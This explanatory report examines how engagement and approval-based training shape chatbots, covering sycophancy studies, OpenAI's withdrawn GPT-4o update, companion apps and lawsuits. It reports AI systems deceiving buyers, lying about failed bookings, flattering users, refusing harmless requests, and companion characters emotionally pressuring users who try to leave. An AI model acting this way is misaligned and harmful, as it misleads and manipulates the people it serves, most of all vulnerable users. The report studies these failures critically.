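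Thirty-eight people also compared sales pitches for 49 products. In 56.2% of 925 choices, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's, nearly the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that what the model learned about selling carries over to real readers. But nobody bought anything, and the test didn't cover elections or social media. A real customer who received a watch case that wasn't silicone could also return it and leave a bad review, and the simulation had no such penalty.

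The experiment suggests that training a model to win over an audience can make it less truthful even when its instructions forbid this, though not always and usually not by much. The model worked for the seller and harmed the reader. If a company trained a shopping assistant on completed purchases, the reader would be the assistant's own user.

### The cost of a warmer manner

A company may also train a model to be friendlier because it expects people to like that, without using their ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this kind of training on five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the facts the same, then trained the models on the results.

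The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and 11.9 when the user said they were sad, so the users who most need kindness may get the least reliable answers.

Training on any new style might damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which got worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

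Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as warmth, so the rewritten replies contained it as well as friendly phrasing. Some of the sycophancy may have come from training on validation directly, so the results don't rule out an assistant that is kind without being sycophantic. But they do show that a company can't assume a model's answers will stay the same when its manner changes. Ibrahim and colleagues see the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as the same kind of problem in a commercial product.

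### Remedies and their cost in ratings

One remedy is to train on more informative feedback. For *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations with chatbots. About 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, and only 1% contained explicit praise. A reward model trained on messages like these beat all the conventional ones in the comparison on two tests that reward factual accuracy. Companies can evidently use users' reactions to make a model accurate as well as pleasant, if they train on complaints and not just on approval.

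These users also complained about refusals that were correct. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find and fix 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples. After the fix, one of their reward models preferred refusing a harmful request in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But when a request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer in only 72% of cases, down from 97%, so a chat model trained with it might well refuse more requests that it should accept. Han and colleagues had tried to filter out similar data at Meta and gained little, so they relied on the separate reward for safety.

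Filtering can also replace one harmful behavior with another. When Williams and colleagues had an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone.

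A simpler remedy is to tell the reward model which answers to favor. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. It then picked less sycophantic answers, but still fell well short of a perfect judge. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model chose among thousands of answers from a model told to be sycophantic. It picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge would have had to pick one only about 25% of the time.

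Other proposals are largely untested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward models for agreeing with users who need correcting. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

Meta's experiment comes closest to showing how much approval companies lose through such restraint. Choosing the moderate weight over the aggressive one meant about 14% fewer hearts, and ignoring hearts altogether meant about 22% fewer. Those are large differences for a product team whose target is hearts.

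These gains look much smaller as a share of all replies. If users send hearts to one reply in a thousand, a 28% increase adds about 0.03 percentage points. In Meta's data, new users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Even if sending hearts caused people to return, the aggressive version's extra hearts would raise those odds by only about 0.02%. A more cheerful tone might also bring back some of the many users who never send hearts, but Meta would need a longer A/B test to find out.

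## What do product decisions at AI companies show?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' approval. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this decision. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, later drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

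### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

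Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Training favours the flattering answer whenever thumbs count for more than 40%. OpenAI didn't give its real weights.

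Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company trusted the good results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

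Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the update was one of a handful of candidates and that staff called it HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it hadn't mentioned that this version increased return visits.

The reporters also heard that the warnings were more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, while OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests,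 but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

Neither account shows that managers expected HH to harm people and released it anyway for growth. They may have sincerely thought users returned because HH was more useful. The decision looks more like unintentional drift than exploitation, although the staff best placed to spot the problem had warned them about it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained online. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In this case users could detect the problem, at least once they compared absurd examples in public, and OpenAI responded quickly.

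However, the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In response to public complaints, OpenAI had removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in the product. It released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

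### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. Some AI experts told the *Times* they were astounded that OpenAI didn't already have one. Anthropic's reliance on business customers is unlikely to explain why it developed the test so early, because in 2022 it had not yet released Claude to the public and had little revenue. Having the test didn't solve the problem, since Claude 2, released in 2023, was sycophantic in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. A company that tests for sycophancy still has to decide how much of it to accept in the models it releases.

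OpenAI's staff had also debated the wider danger in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. Some employees worried about users who had become emotionally dependent on the app, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This history makes it harder for OpenAI as a whole to plead ignorance, but it doesn't show what the people who approved HH in 2025 were thinking.

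### Harm that an average can hide

Most people who used the flattering versions of GPT-4o probably found them pleasant or irritating, but a few had much worse experiences. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

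OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them may have been ill or lonely before they started using ChatGPT.

An A/B test would be a poor way to protect such a small group. In a trial of 100,000 people, 0.07% is 70 people. If a new version led all 70 to talk to ChatGPT for hours a day, average use would rise slightly, and the company would count it as a small success. Williams and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. In spring 2025, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had no other measure that would have caught the problem.

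After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Anything that prolongs a conversation may therefore also make it less safe.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for, and its internal targets

That same month, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it wanted to measure success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI argued that people would subscribe long term if ChatGPT helped them, so the company's goals were aligned with theirs.

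Return visits are probably a better proxy than minutes, and Chai's tests showed that the two can diverge. But people in OpenAI's A/B test came back to HH more often, and within days the company decided that HH was bad for them. A company that treats every return as evidence of usefulness can't learn from return rates that its product has become a bad habit.

OpenAI started measuring use systematically in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that this was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important metric.

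In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack messages. He linked to a memo of goals, which included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Palazzolo and Drew reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that leaders had also hoped for a billion weekly users by then. ChatGPT later reached 910 million and was still only approaching a billion seven months after the deadline, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

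Staff could meet a 5% target without making the model flatter people, for example by building a better search tool or a faster model. But Turley connected the weak response with the safer version, which suggests that making the model less restrained would be an easier way to meet the target. GPT-5's restraint had evidently made it less appealing to users, and OpenAI was under pressure to regain that appeal.

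OpenAI's next steps fit that explanation, but they also fit others. In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users who found GPT-5 cold had been asking for this. OpenAI let them choose a personality, with options such as "candid" and "friendly". According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, then made its responses "more measured and grounded in tone" less than three weeks later, which doesn't look like a steady return to flattery.

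OpenAI has kept adjusting its models to what users seem to like. In January 2026, it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at its two lighter settings, after observing that users prefer faster responses. This presumably also saved computing power. Users could choose a longer setting, but those who kept the default couldn't easily tell whether a faster answer was worse.

### Bringing GPT-4o back, then retiring it

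When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no transition period. Users protested at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman restored the model for paying users. He said OpenAI would decide how long to keep it based on how much people used it.

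OpenAI was responding to what its customers said they wanted, and some of them had strong reasons. A marketer in Arizona, interviewed for a *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. But in October Altman said publicly that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. From then on, OpenAI was selling access to a product it knew was bad for some of its users. One defence of that decision is that it respected adults' choices. Abruptly removing the model again could also have hurt people who depended on it.

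OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users fifteen days' notice although Altman had promised plenty. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it didn't mention harm. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that in internal meetings officials had also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harmful outcomes.

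The 0.1% figure understates how much GPT-4o's users liked it. Only subscribers could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If the figure refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it amounts to 900,000 people, or just under 2% of the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI reported that February. The number could be considerably lower if the figure refers to daily users.

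More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement, and Fortune (2026) reported that messages about the model flooded the live chat when Altman appeared on a podcast. These protests are good evidence that some people had become deeply attached to a model, but weak evidence about the typical user, who had moved to a newer model or never had the choice.

They also came when OpenAI could afford to ignore them. If 900,000 people had each cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost $18 million a month, which is small for a company that took in $10 billion in one quarter later that year. In 2024 and 2025, people inside OpenAI had credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users, according to To Vima. The company retired the model only after most of its commercial value had gone, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up growth to protect users.

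Business and education customers had a little longer. OpenAI let them keep GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

### Teasers and daily briefings

Some design choices encourage people to keep using a model without changing the advice it gives. In early 2026, ChatGPT often ended its answers with a hook, such as "You'll never believe…" or a promise to reveal three more things. Online publishers have long used such hooks to earn clicks, and they work like the previews that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

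On March 16, OpenAI said it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". Its examples included the milder "If you want…", which is often just a polite offer to do the next part of a job. TechRadar described the teasers as a quirk of the latest model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wrote them into the model's instructions or deliberately trained for them. They could have arisen unintentionally from training on users' reactions, since people who accept an offer send another message, or from imitating the many web pages that contain such phrases. In either case, OpenAI reduced phrasing that probably increased the number of messages but also annoyed people.

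ChatGPT Pulse was a deliberate product decision. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced it in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Pulse did research overnight, based on a user's past chats and connected apps, and delivered the results each morning. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) described five to ten cards a day, each of which could be "an excuse to begin a conversation with the chatbot".

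Pulse's cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved or opened them, which gave people a reason to check in every morning. But Pulse showed a short, finite set of cards, unlike a social media feed, and users could say what they wanted to see or turn it off. A briefing like this could save time if it replaced half an hour of scrolling.

OpenAI offered Pulse only to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan and later retired it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that proactive features work best when users can steer them, and that tasks within Pulse had seen "strong engagement". People who want a daily briefing can now schedule one themselves, which gives them more control because ChatGPT no longer starts the conversation unless they have asked it to. But OpenAI cites engagement as well as usefulness, and a user who schedules a daily task will probably return at least as reliably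 as one who glances at Pulse's cards.

### Adult content

OpenAI gave up its plan to allow erotic conversations, a product that many people would probably have paid for. The company had banned developers from using its technology for adult content in 2021. In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but the only reason OpenAI gave was the principle of "treating adults like adults". It repeated that principle in January, when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o.

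OpenAI then delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature. The technology also wasn't ready, because OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate across all of them would have let about 12 million through.

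OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research before releasing an option for adult content in ChatGPT. In September 2026 the option still had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Investors were among those who objected, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always favour more engagement. They reportedly worried about the effect of sexual AI content on society. They may also have worried about their investment, since a scandal involving children could cost OpenAI far more than the feature would earn. In this case, either concern would have led to the same decision.

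### Choices that may reduce use

OpenAI has also introduced features that could reduce how much people use ChatGPT. In August 2025 it added reminders during long sessions that ask whether it is a good time for a break. Users can choose "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". Continuing takes only one click, so OpenAI gives up little usage by showing the reminder. It could still learn from how users respond. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that if many people leave when a platform offers them a break, they were probably staying on impulse. OpenAI's announcement didn't say how many users leave after seeing the reminder.

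OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should respond to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the person weigh the decision, rather than simply answering. This is a real change from telling people what they want to hear, but it probably makes conversations longer, so it isn't clear that the company gives anything up.

OpenAI's restrictions for teenagers go further. In August 2026, the company began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes this as stopping the chatbot from acting human. For some teenagers, that will remove much of the appeal. But a restriction reduces use only if it works. In October, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*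 that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had found the promised safeguards weren't working as described.

### What the lawsuits can show about motive

By then, OpenAI faced many lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users. In November 2025 it had faced five over deaths, and the following February a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing of another person. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that engagement and long conversations came ahead of safety in GPT-4o. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

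On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August. The states used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so the suits are better evidence of a coordinated legal strategy than of eight separate investigations reaching the same conclusion. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

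A complaint contains one side's allegations, written to persuade. A lawyer for some of the plaintiffs has said that OpenAI knew its chatbot was killing people, which goes well beyond what the published evidence about the April 2025 decision shows. OpenAI has called the cases heartbreaking and says it continues to train ChatGPT to recognise distress. Plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. That is plausible given the internal concern about harm, but the lawyers have an interest in saying so.

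Lawsuits can, however, force a company to hand over documents that reporters never see. For the April 2025 update, the most useful would be the full A/B test results for HH and the messages among the people who approved it. The case that OpenAI exploited its users would be much stronger if these documents showed that managers discussed the risk to vulnerable users and released HH anyway because it brought people back. If the documents show only that those who approved HH liked the test results and discounted a vague complaint about tone, OpenAI's account would hold up fairly well.

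## What happens when the product is companionship?

The makers of companion apps sell attachment, so they can't describe it as a side effect of building a useful assistant, as OpenAI can with users' attachment to GPT-4o. Their apps are therefore the clearest test of whether a product people want to keep using is also good for them.

### How companion apps earn money

Replika offers each user a single companion, while Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz let people choose from a range of characters. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that all five apps sold premium extras at the time of the study, and that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also showed advertisements.

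Some of the extras are conveniences, such as the faster responses and additional chat styles that Character.AI's subscription buys, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. Others are closer to selling the relationship itself, as when Replika reserved romance for paying users. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Companion apps also give characters lasting personas and a memory of past conversations, and some characters can message the user first (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*).

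People use companion chatbots heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

But heavy use did not make Character.AI profitable. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media found in the chief executive's court declaration. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month. Even in the company's best month, total revenue was $5.3 million, about half of what it spent on computing in an average month of 2025. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every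 conversation, so the company spends more on a devoted user who pays nothing the more that user chats.

Character.AI responded by moving to cheaper chips and models. It also added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Its financial trouble therefore pushed it towards the kinds of revenue that most reward engagement, since both can turn extra use into extra income. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the business was unsustainable even without them.

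### When users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the company a chance to try to keep them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half.

Researchers tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app, and two people judged whether the reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. PolyBuzz's characters did so 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%, an average of 37% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, never did; it is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social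 purpose.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some characters said they would suffer if the user left, and a few acted out grabbing the user's arm.

The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted this behaviour. A character written as a jealous lover will object when the user leaves, and a model could also learn to do this from fiction or from users' reactions. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it shows advertisements and had used reward models to keep people talking, so the link with commercial incentives isn't simple.

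De Freitas and colleagues then tested how the tactics affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
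|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" hook. After every tactic, some of the extra messages came from angry people writing back to complain. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed only to be polite. One, whose companion had grabbed their arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

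The paper's headline finding is that these tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because nearly everyone who got an ordinary goodbye left straight away. Even the most effective tactic kept people for little more than a minute and a half on average.

The hook looks like the best of these tactics for a company, because it added the most time without significantly raising people's intention to quit. People rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't seem to hold it against the company. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The comparison may make the hook look slightly better than it is, because the ordinary goodbye in the quitting experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put people off. The researchers also didn't measure whether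 anyone actually came back or quit.

### Wanting more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can keep wanting something they like less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that seeks a relationship can make liking and wanting diverge.

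The researchers altered an open model from Meta with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity that makes a trait stronger or weaker. At a strength of +1, the model was warm, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to build a bond. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at zero it behaved normally. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

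In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the colder ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month, even as they felt less and less understood. By the end of the study, they were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so the end of the study may have caused some of it.

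Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that relationship-seeking behaviour by the AI put one extra person in this group for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The classification is based on whether each person's ratings rose or fell over four weeks and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

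The attachment brought no measurable benefit. Warm and cold versions of the AI left people with the same emotional health on average, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small difference. People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, which suggests that the conversations weren't harmful but that the time could have been better spent. That comparison is weaker, though, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

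The trial also suggests how warm a company would make a product if it wanted people to become attached. Attachment peaked at a strength of about +0.5, and people reacted against the warmest version. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so ordinary assistants were fairly close to the peak. Memory had surprisingly little effect on most outcomes.

### Time spent and loneliness

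The trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI is often cited as showing that chatbots make people lonely. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

Because participants were randomly assigned, some of the results are good evidence of cause. The expressive voice led people to spend 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. People who were given personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. However, the voices also changed how long people talked, which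 makes this adjusted comparison harder to interpret.

The result that attracted the most attention is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even allowing for how they had started. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might well have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

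*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a November 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey has the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because lonely people may be more likely to try AI companions. It does, however, count against the idea that AI companions are mainly for people with nobody else. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of users.

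Other experiments have found that AI companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. They had also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness fell in the control group too, so some of the improvement over the week would have happened anyway.

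This is compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood right after a conversation but not their well-being after a month. The people who spent three weeks with an agreeable assistant felt better after talking to it but ended up slightly less satisfied with human company. The relief seems real but brief, though it may still be well worth having for somebody facing a bad evening alone. These experiments assigned chatbots to volunteers, and people who seek out Replika themselves may benefit more from it or be harmed more.

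### Children and the lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. The case was settled, so there was no verdict on whether those conversations caused his death. But it set off a wave of similar suits, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

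A year later, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then gradually lower the limit and end access by November 25. The company also promised a new system for checking ages. According to the Australian regulator eSafety, teenagers could still use other features, such as interactive stories. Character.AI gave up much of the use by some of its keenest customers, but only after several lawsuits had made it expensive to keep them.

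The bankruptcy then raised the question of who would own the conversations. In December 2026, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid worth just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the platform had about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to transferring chat histories without firm privacy protections. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that minors' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. Adults' chat histories would be transferred so that those users could keep using their accounts. The court planned to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

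### Does an adult's choice settle the matter?

Many adults who use AI companions know what they are choosing. After a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious, and on average they saw theirs as more of a tool than a friend. Users can also have good reasons for their choice. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. An outsider who thinks they would be better off phoning a friend may not know how such calls have gone before.

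That is a strong argument for letting adults use these products, but a weaker one that the products benefit them, because using an AI companion can itself make people want one. People also acquire tastes for music and running by doing them, and nobody thinks that makes those tastes suspect. But running usually makes people fitter, whereas in the trial the warmer AI made people want more companionship without improving their well-being.

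People also choose companions with incomplete information, and they may have no say in how the relationship ends. Someone who confides in a companion for two years may understand that it is software, yet not expect the company to remove part of its personality or sell their conversations in a bankruptcy. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer.

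Choosing a companion doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does to keep the user talking. A user's choice to open the app every night because they value it deserves respect, and so does their choice to say goodnight. A company that takes users' choices seriously would let them leave, as Flourish did in all 200 tests.

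## How did advertising enter chat assistants, and how does it work?

Some companion apps were already showing advertisements while most general-purpose assistants had none. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot inside the Bing search engine, was an early exception. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of chatbot advertising, mentions that Bing Chat was serving advertisements in 2023. Advertisers were already bidding for space beside Bing's search results, so Microsoft could offer them space in the chat as well.

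Google had the same advantage. In 2024 it began placing advertisements around AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries shown above ordinary search results, and in 2025 it started testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search. Qiu and Mei explain that advertisements can appear above, below or, in some countries, inside an Overview. These advertisements come from campaigns that advertisers have already set up for Google's other services.

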